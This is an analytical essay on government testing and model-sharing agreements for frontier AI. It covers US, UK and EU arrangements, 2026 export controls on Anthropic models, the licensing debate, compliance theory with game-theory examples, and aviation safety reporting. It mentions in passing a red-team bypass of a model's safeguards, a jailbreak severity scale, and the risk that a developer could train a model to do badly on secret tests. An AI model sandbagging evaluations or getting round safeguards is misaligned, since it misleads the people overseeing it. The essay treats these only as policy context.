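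The US agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

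Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified facilities. NIST says the results support "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding of AI within government. Its announcement doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

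The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models by agreement with developers. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor published results from joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, so outsiders could read at least part of the findings.

The EU relies more on written reports. A company that signs the Code of Practice writes a report on each new model, describing the model's abilities, the risks the company assessed, any outside evaluations, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally sends this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later. The company doesn't have to wait for the Office's approval before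 releasing the model.

This is the only one of the four arrangements backed by an enforceable statute, but it looks like the weakest, since officials may get the full report after the public gets the model. The Commission has also sought direct access when it wanted more than a report. On June 1 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

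### From Mythos to the executive order

In the United States, events began in April 2026, when Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without having the power to block them.

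A draft executive order from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, attributes part of their opposition to a fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, President Trump signed a version with a 30-day window.

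That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access.

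The text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a review before public release. It sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners, so a developer could keep to the 30 days and still launch publicly much later.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models.

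### The export controls and GPT-5.6

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

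The Commerce Department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence as the legal basis for the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

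The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models. If its findings are correct, the order took a model away from users worldwide over an ability that other products already offered.

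A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said the dealings had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed, according to Anthropic, that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

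Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown the government its launch plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's abilities, and two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. On July 8 the administration gave what Axios called a green light for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

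### The case that this is licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until an authority gives permission. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and made the argument at length in an earlier article there, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after the government had shut down Anthropic's models, and that the later go-ahead made official approval part of the launch.

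People with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted that the order would lead to compulsory preapproval, and by June 26 considered the prediction correct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wording also supports this conclusion. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

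The export controls probably didn't legally contradict the order's disclaimer, though Conner's article for the think tank treats them as a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, so it doesn't stop Commerce from using export law, or any other law, to similar effect. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute, and the order cites none. That may be true of the order, but the government's leverage came from export controls.

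"Licensing" may not be the right word. The controls on Fable 5 came after its release, and no rule required Anthropic to seek approval beforehand. OpenAI accepted a delay of about two weeks, which it called a short-term step, and no company is known to have refused such a request and launched anyway. GPT-5.6 had something very like a licence. Whether every covered model now needs one depends on what would happen to a company that refused, which outsiders can't easily judge because of the framework's secrecy.

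Tillipman, a specialist in government contracting, describes a slower way for participation to become a requirement. Federal agencies can't easily judge the hacking ability of a frontier model, so they will probably favour suppliers whose models have been through the government's process. An agency might first give bidders credit for taking part and later make it a condition of the contract. Contractors could then pass the condition on to model developers that never deal with the government directly.

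FedRAMP, the federal program for checking the security of cloud services, is a fairly close precedent for a soft arrangement hardening into law. It began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical requirement for selling to them. Congress put it into statute only later. One difference is that FedRAMP had a public baseline that companies could read and prepare for.

### What caused the stronger action

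CAISI and its predecessor had worked with developers for nearly two years without any binding limit following. Within about two months of Mythos appearing, the government had written an executive order and taken two models offline. The warning behind the June action came from Amazon, not government testers, and the legal power came from a trade law passed in 2018, so the action doesn't suggest that sharing models had built the capacity for binding limits.

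Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The government had not yet finished the test that might have supplied a threshold, and the order gave officials until August to develop it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that a workable mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

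A sudden jump in capability therefore explains the timing much better than the testing agreements do. The government had also been fighting with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models, which may have contributed. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

Sharing still helped the government lift the controls, because CAISI had an established relationship with Anthropic and staff who could test the new safeguards. Without them, Commerce would have had to rely on Anthropic's claims about the safeguards or keep the models offline for longer. Sharing also let officials ask OpenAI for a limited release, because OpenAI had previewed its model to them before the public had access. Officials who first hear of a model on launch day can only react, as they did with Fable 5.

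The evidence partly supports the claim that modest measures make stronger ones easier. Officials had a chance to intervene because they received early notice, and testing gave them grounds to stop, but their motive and legal authority for intervening came from elsewhere. The evidence also covers only one administration and two companies over a few weeks, and other governments with similar testing programmes might have responded differently to Mythos.

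The June 12 order was hard law in only one of the three properties that Abbott and colleagues use to measure an agreement. It scored high on obligation, since Anthropic needed a licence by law. It scored low on precision, because no published standard specified which abilities would trigger controls or what would end them. It also gave no independent body authority to settle disputes. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar criticism by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

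### The costs of unpublished rules

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Officials presented it to selected companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph the document, so those companies are partly relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The final copy had no process for public incident reporting, even though the Hugging Face breach had become public two weeks earlier.

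The government will keep models in high-security storage and log who uses them, and officials from several offices will take part in reviews, according to an earlier report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models are covered, where the threshold lies or who counts as a trusted partner. Conner adds that it isn't clear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could weaken the British testing programme, which depends on American developers.

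Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from the questions. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Tillipman accepts confidential testing but objects to a secret standard, and proposes that CAISI publish the method, accredited outside assessors run the tests, and the NSA keep the threat details in a classified annex. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also says a public trigger, such as the computing power used in training, could be useful, provided that officials also test for dangerous abilities. A company could then tell early whether to expect a review.

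The lack of published rules hurts small developers more than large ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework by its own terms does not restrict open models once they are public, but a small company that hasn't seen the framework can't plan a launch around it.

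Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that delays one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find any.

Attempts to obtain the rules have had limited success. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and by mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed very little. In early November the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CAISI has also become less open. Tillipman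 cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

### Whether companies will keep sharing

Despite what happened to Anthropic, companies have so far promised to share more, not less. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. OpenAI cooperated too, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* it objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

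These promises are weak evidence that developers are willing to accept oversight, because developers also want government contracts and, as Tillipman points out, accepting a voluntary system is the best argument against a mandatory one. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. The framework therefore gives Chinese developers little reason to take part.

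It is easier to pressure a company into sharing a model than into being candid about it. A company that hands over a model on schedule may still avoid writing down a worrying result, or wait until it has a fix before mentioning the problem. After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, the government responded with controls that shut the model down worldwide. As a result, another company might now hesitate to report a similar flaw in a partner's model, or be quicker to report one in a competitor's.

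Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests were right. If a government adopted such a scale and published the score at which it would act, companies would have a better idea of what they risk by reporting a flaw.

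## Why a modest agreement might help or hinder a stronger one

AI developers have had formal agreements to share models with governments only since 2024, which is too recent to show whether such agreements lead to stronger ones. Political scientists and lawyers have argued about the same question since the early 1990s, drawing on treaties on trade, pollution and weapons. Their theories concern countries, which have no government above them, so the theories fit an AI treaty better than a state law enforced by courts and a prosecutor. But much of the reasoning applies wherever parties can hide what they do or decline to go further.

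### The case for starting soft

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, begin with the advantages of hard law but emphasise that states, firms and activists often prefer softer agreements, so a soft agreement is not necessarily a failed attempt at a hard one. Soft agreements are usually quicker to conclude, and they let the parties see how a problem develops before committing themselves. A government that can't yet tell whether a rule on AI would hurt its own companies more than its rivals' has good reason to wait before making a binding commitment.

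This helps explain why soft agreements often come first, but it only partly supports the hope that they will become stronger. Better information can reduce a government's uncertainty but may not reduce its wish to stay free to act. Parties that chose a soft agreement because it suited them may be content to keep it.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is more optimistic, arguing that states tend to keep their agreements even when punishment is unlikely. States sign only agreements that serve their interests to some degree, and long negotiations can change what officials think those interests are. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to win over colleagues. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or expertise, or the required changes take time. Chayes and Chayes recommend better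 ways of settling disputes, practical help and more transparency, with penalties only for egregious cases.

In their account, transparency works by forcing a state to explain itself, after which other states examine its excuses one by one until it has to comply or openly defy the rule. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union had a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country. The Soviet government maintained that the radar tracked objects in space. The United States raised the matter for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The case shows that persistent questioning can work, but the United States had also tied progress on later arms agreements to the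 outcome, which was a penalty of sorts, and a radar that size is hard to hide.

Chayes and Chayes also describe how a weak agreement can grow stronger. Negotiators start with light obligations ("a low obligational ante") and add to them as they gain experience. For example, a 1985 treaty on ozone research led to binding cuts two years later. Chayes and Chayes think such first agreements may be the start of more serious attention to a problem, though activists often complain that they settle for the lowest common denominator.

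Their evidence on reporting is less encouraging. States have generally done badly at filing the reports that treaties require, and other members tend to forgive this when the reports are not central to the agreement. Members of the ozone treaty worked hard to fix gaps in reporting because its limits could not work without accurate figures. This suggests that a binding limit can improve reporting, whereas those who favor starting with disclosure expect reporting to come first.

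### What high compliance can hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts their wrong notes, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. She hasn't noticed that her orchestras now play easier pieces. States similarly choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. High compliance without penalties may therefore mean only that the treaties required little.

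Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. By this measure, the early nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. Companies' compliance with California's SB 53 is hard to interpret because they may have done much of what it requires even without the law.

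In one model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by suspending the deal. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the agreement. A 5% cut holds if a violation leads to two periods of suspension. Even permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment, and beyond some depth no available punishment is enough.

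World trade rules fit this prediction. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization brought more demanding rules in the 1990s, and it authorises retaliation unless all members agree to reject it. Downs and colleagues conclude from the negotiations that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

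The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War fit this theory less well, because they made deep cuts without any provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier weapons programme is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe what states would have done had they not signed. The optimists have a similar problem. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a general tendency to comply is a useful assumption that they cannot prove.

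Both sides discuss oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check, and actual discharges were often several times the limit. In 1978 regulators began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise how easy the new rule was to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that broke it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The case shows that changing what a rule requires can make compliance much easier to verify, but because the new rule made both detection and punishment easier, it is unclear which mattered more.

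### Two rivals and the chance of getting caught

A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose two rival companies or countries can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Each gains 3 a year if both hold back, and 1 a year if both race. If one races secretly while the other holds back, the secret racer gains 5 a year until its rival finds out, after which both race forever.

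Each side values a gain next year at 80% of the same gain now, a discount factor of 0.8. Holding back forever is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15, and racing forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

Let *q* be the chance each year that the rival detects the cheating, and *V* the total value of cheating. The cheater gains 5 this year. Next year it either faces an endless race, with probability *q*, or is in the same position as before and can expect *V* again:

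V = 5 + 0.8 × [5q + (1 − q)V]

Solving for *V* gives:

V = (5 + 4q) / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| Chance of detection each year | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 19.3 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 15.0 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 15 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 15 |

Cheating is the better option for a country when the yearly chance of detection is below 25%, and restraint is better when it is above 25%. A cheater can expect to race undisturbed for about ten years if the chance is 10%, but for only about two years if it is 50%.

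The calculation also shows why success with a modest agreement may be weak evidence that a stronger one would work. Suppose a mild agreement gives each side 1.5 a year and a secret cheater 1.7. A 10% chance of detection is enough to sustain it. A strict agreement that gives each side 4 and a secret cheater 9 requires about a 42% chance of detection. A monitoring system that detects cheating 10% of the time could therefore support perfect compliance with the mild agreement for decades and still be far too weak for the strict one.

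Cheating is harder to deter when the parties are impatient. If the discount factor in the original example falls to 0.5, even certain detection only makes cheating and restraint equally attractive. A government or company might be this impatient if it expects a short lead in AI to be decisive, since the threat of a race would matter little if it expected to win before the race began.

### Self-reports and the price of checking them

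If a party is determined to cheat, its own reports do little to raise the chance of detection. A party that is secretly racing will report that it is holding back, just as an honest one would, because the truth would end its advantage. Its rival can't tell from the reports whether it is honest, and shorter deadlines or longer forms don't help. An inspector, an employee who speaks up or an outside researcher has to compare the reports with the facts. If inspectors examined a party in half of all years and had a 50% chance of finding a hidden programme each time, the chance of detection would be 25% a year, just enough to make restraint as attractive as cheating.

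Self-reports are more useful when the problem is carelessness or a lack of skill, which Chayes and Chayes think is more common. If there are inspectors, self-reports also make their job easier. When a developer has to declare all its large training runs, any undeclared one an inspector finds is a violation, whatever the developer says the run was for.

Treaties differ widely in who gathers information on compliance. Xinyuan Dai contrasts the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which an international organisation carries out routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaties. Dai also points out that scholars had often credited institutions with providing this information without specifying how the institutions get it.

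Detection also has to lead to a response, because in the calculation above, a rival who notices cheating but does nothing has the same effect as one who never notices. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, Japan committed serious violations, often in secret. According to a history that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of them, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about or suspected.

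Better verification can also make the inspected state less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is why rivals so seldom limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security, and in many cases no level of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman reach the same main results in a version of their model where both sides can arm, rather than only one.

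Suppose, in the same example, that inspections expose secrets worth 1 a year to each side for as long as the agreement lasts. Restraint then brings 2 a year and secret racing brings 4, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 50%. If the secrets are worth 1.5 a year, even certain detection is only just enough. Above that, no inspection system can sustain the agreement, even though both sides would prefer restraint to a race.

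An AI inspector who checks that a company isn't training a forbidden model might also see its training methods, security weaknesses and military work, all of which a rival would value. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related difficulty, which is that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military competition without losing the civilian benefits. Inspection methods that confirm compliance with a limit while revealing little else might therefore help a binding agreement more than additional reports would.

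### Few members or many

A modest agreement can attract many members, but those members may then struggle to strengthen it. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) addresses this problem and offers a reason to start with a small group of committed states and admit others later.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the argument with eleven states arranged from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. Members vote on a single policy. If all eleven states belong, a simple majority settles on the level the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing belong, they settle on the level the third state prefers, which is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept the stricter standard.

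Gilligan objects that this result depends on a requirement that every member adopt the same policy. Many agreements set different obligations for different members. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that gives each member its own limit. In one example, without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the heaviest polluter | Treaty with all five |
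|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of three other states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heaviest polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the heaviest polluter makes the treaty deeper overall. That state makes a modest cut, and three of the others gain enough from it to accept larger cuts of their own. The proposer pollutes slightly more, but total pollution is over a third lower than under the smaller treaty.

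In the model, no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, so no state can stay out and still benefit from the others' cuts. Gilligan acknowledges this limit, which is important because real treaties usually take effect without every state's acceptance, giving reluctant states a reason to stay out. In the example, the heaviest polluter would be better off outside a treaty among the other four.

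For AI, the choice between few and many members would depend partly on the kind of rule. If every country had to accept the same ban on training models above a certain size, the least willing members would probably weaken it. A broad agreement could still be demanding if countries could accept different limits, much as the FRONTIER Act would give developers of different sizes different duties. But a country may refuse to accept a lower limit than its rival's. Some AI risks also may not add up the way pollution does, since one reckless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. That would make it more important to include the least willing countries, and would also give them more power to demand weak terms.

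Later work suggests that the stage of an agreement matters too. Chacha and Nussipov's *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* argues that large groups tend to reach shallower trade agreements at first because their members want different things, but expects this trade-off to disappear in follow-up agreements. That would favour starting broad and deepening later. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, however, broad and shallow agreements are short-lived while narrow and deep ones last a long time, though a small group can also grow into a large one.

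### What would make reporting lead to limits

For reporting to cause hardening, and not merely come before it, most of the following would have to be true:

1. The reports tell the parties something important that they didn't know, and someone other than the reporting party can confirm it.
2. The information changes what a reluctant party wants, for instance by showing that the danger is greater than it thought or that restraint would cost it less.
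3. The parties have a way to add duties without starting again. Some treaties, for example, let members change a technical annex by a vote.
4. The parties can verify a limit without exposing secrets worth more to them than the agreement.
5. Someone is willing and able to respond to violations.
6. The limit would not have come anyway, or would have come later or in a weaker form.

Reporting can directly supply information and help build institutions. It gives officials practice, common definitions and a reason to keep meeting. It does much less to protect secrets during inspections or to make anyone willing to punish violations, so a reporting agreement could work well for years without creating all the conditions a binding limit needs.

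The hardest condition to establish is whether the limit would have come anyway. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In a 2026 book described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that solving the technical problem of verification achieves little until both sides are open to a deal. Even if an existing reporting system doesn't cause the limit, it may still be valuable by helping the parties act quickly when an accident or a new leader makes them open to one.

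### How it could delay them

Passing a modest law takes political effort that its supporters might have put into a stronger one. Once it passes, legislators can tell voters that they have acted, and opponents of further rules can ask for several years to see how it works. This hinders stronger rules only if they had a chance of passing. The Illinois audit requirement suggests that a modest first law does not always use up the political will for another.

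False reassurance could do more damage. Suppose the two rivals in the example believe that their reporting system would expose cheating half the time, when the true figure is 10%. If one trusts the system and holds back, the other can gain by racing in secret once it discovers how weak the system is. The trusting party would have been safer without reports if their absence had led it to demand inspections or prepare for a race. Regular filings that contain no bad news are especially likely to create false reassurance, because they look the same whether nothing has gone wrong or nobody has checked.

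An agreement can also stay at the level its least willing members accept. To reach consensus on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, governments removed any meaningful restriction on dumping and left out enforcement, and pollution then increased. If every member must consent to a change, the members who weakened the original text can also block stronger rules later. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, exchange information but have never agreed on a system of inspections.

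Even parties that support a rule may want to keep its penalties low. Downs and colleagues explain that political leaders sometimes expect to break trade rules when a recession or a powerful industry makes protection tempting. The leaders therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to bear when they need to cheat. An AI developer or government that expects to fall behind has a similar reason to support reporting but resist a penalty that would stop it from catching up.

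The two schools make different predictions about older agreements. If Chayes and Chayes are right, some of these agreements should have become much stricter through transparency, persuasion and practical help, with little use of penalties. If Downs and colleagues are right, stricter limits should usually have come with stronger enforcement, and agreements without stronger enforcement should have stayed shallow even if their members complied well.

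## What safety reporting did in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have run safety reporting systems for about half a century, long enough to test those predictions. In both industries, the binding rules came first. The United States began licensing pilots in the 1920s and civilian reactors in the 1950s, and regulators could ground an airline or shut a plant before anyone offered them confidential reports. The two histories are good evidence of what reporting adds to binding rules, but weaker evidence that reporting produces such rules where few exist, as with AI.

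### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach without giving an altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, in an area where the ground rose almost that high.

Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and landed safely. The crew told United, which had just started a programme that let pilots report anonymously and without punishment. United contacted the Dulles control tower and warned its own pilots, but saw no need to make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. There was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. Witnesses told investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because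 they feared punishment, according to the accident report, which the FAA (2022) has republished.

Fear explains only part of the failure, because the FAA had received warnings. TWA wrote to it in July 1970 that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous, and the Air Force had raised a similar question in 1967. The FAA cautioned its controllers in December 1970 but cancelled the notice six months later. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known a misunderstanding was possible, but the investigators found that the evidence did not support this. A better reporting channel would have reached TWA's pilots, but it would not have made the FAA act on the warnings it received.

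### A recipient that cannot punish

The FAA launched a reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised to waive penalties for most people who used it. Pilots distrusted the offer because the FAA could also suspend their licences. Linda Connell, a NASA official, later told the pilots' association AOPA that the programme received no reports in six months, and that the main pilots' union wanted someone else to receive them. Her timing may be slightly off, because by August the FAA had agreed to hand the work to NASA, which does research on aviation but doesn't regulate it. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by Reynard, a director of the new system, also attributes the change to pilots' distrust of the FAA.

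NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976. Anyone can send it a report. Staff first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which they pass to the authorities with the names attached. An analyst removes everything that could identify the people involved from all other reports, sometimes after phoning the sender for details. NASA stamps the date on the part of the form with the sender's name, returns it to the sender, and keeps no copy. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

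The stamped strip also helps the sender claim protection, which Reynard divides into two kinds. Under "use immunity", the FAA cannot use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA waives the penalty for the violation itself, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for this waiver:

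- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still put the violation on record, but it imposes no fine or suspension. The original 1976 waiver was broader, and the FAA narrowed it in 1979 after some controversy. Reynard thinks the original waiver would eventually have made the whole programme fail, because the FAA also had rules to enforce. Reynard also thinks a reporting system might succeed without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

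The waiver does not seem to have disrupted enforcement at first. In the first three months, only 16 of the 169 incidents the FAA asked NASA about had a matching report (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). People also quickly trusted NASA as the new recipient of reports. About 99% of the 1,464 reports in that period gave enough detail for NASA to contact the sender.

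Fifty years later, the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Few lead to an immediate warning; in February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The rest are still useful, because a report that looks trivial alone may reveal a pattern when analysts compare it with others. Airlines and repair stations also run their own schemes in partnership with the FAA and usually a union or similar body. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these at 262 operators.

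### Compulsory investigation under Annex 13

Accidents go through a separate and much older system. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires a country to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory. Annex 13, first adopted in 1951, sets out how to investigate. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can all take part, as can the operator's country. Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any attempt to assign blame has to happen separately.

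In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the board's chair, Homendy (2026), describes a duty to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. An airline can't decline a crash investigation, whereas pilots report near misses to NASA voluntarily. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. Wei and Heim think this lack of regulatory power, together with some insulation from politics, makes companies more willing to cooperate.

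The international aviation rules have become stronger in one important way, because governments' compliance is now audited. A government may depart from an annex if it notifies the others, but for decades nobody systematically checked whether governments met the standards they had accepted. In 1992 the FAA began assessing foreign regulators and restricting flights by airlines from countries that fell short. The UN's aviation agency started voluntary audits a few years later and made them compulsory in 1999. Compliance is therefore verified and failure can be penalized, much as Downs and colleagues would predict. The pressure for these changes came from crashes and from American control over access to a valuable market, and there is little sign that pilots' voluntary reports contributed much.

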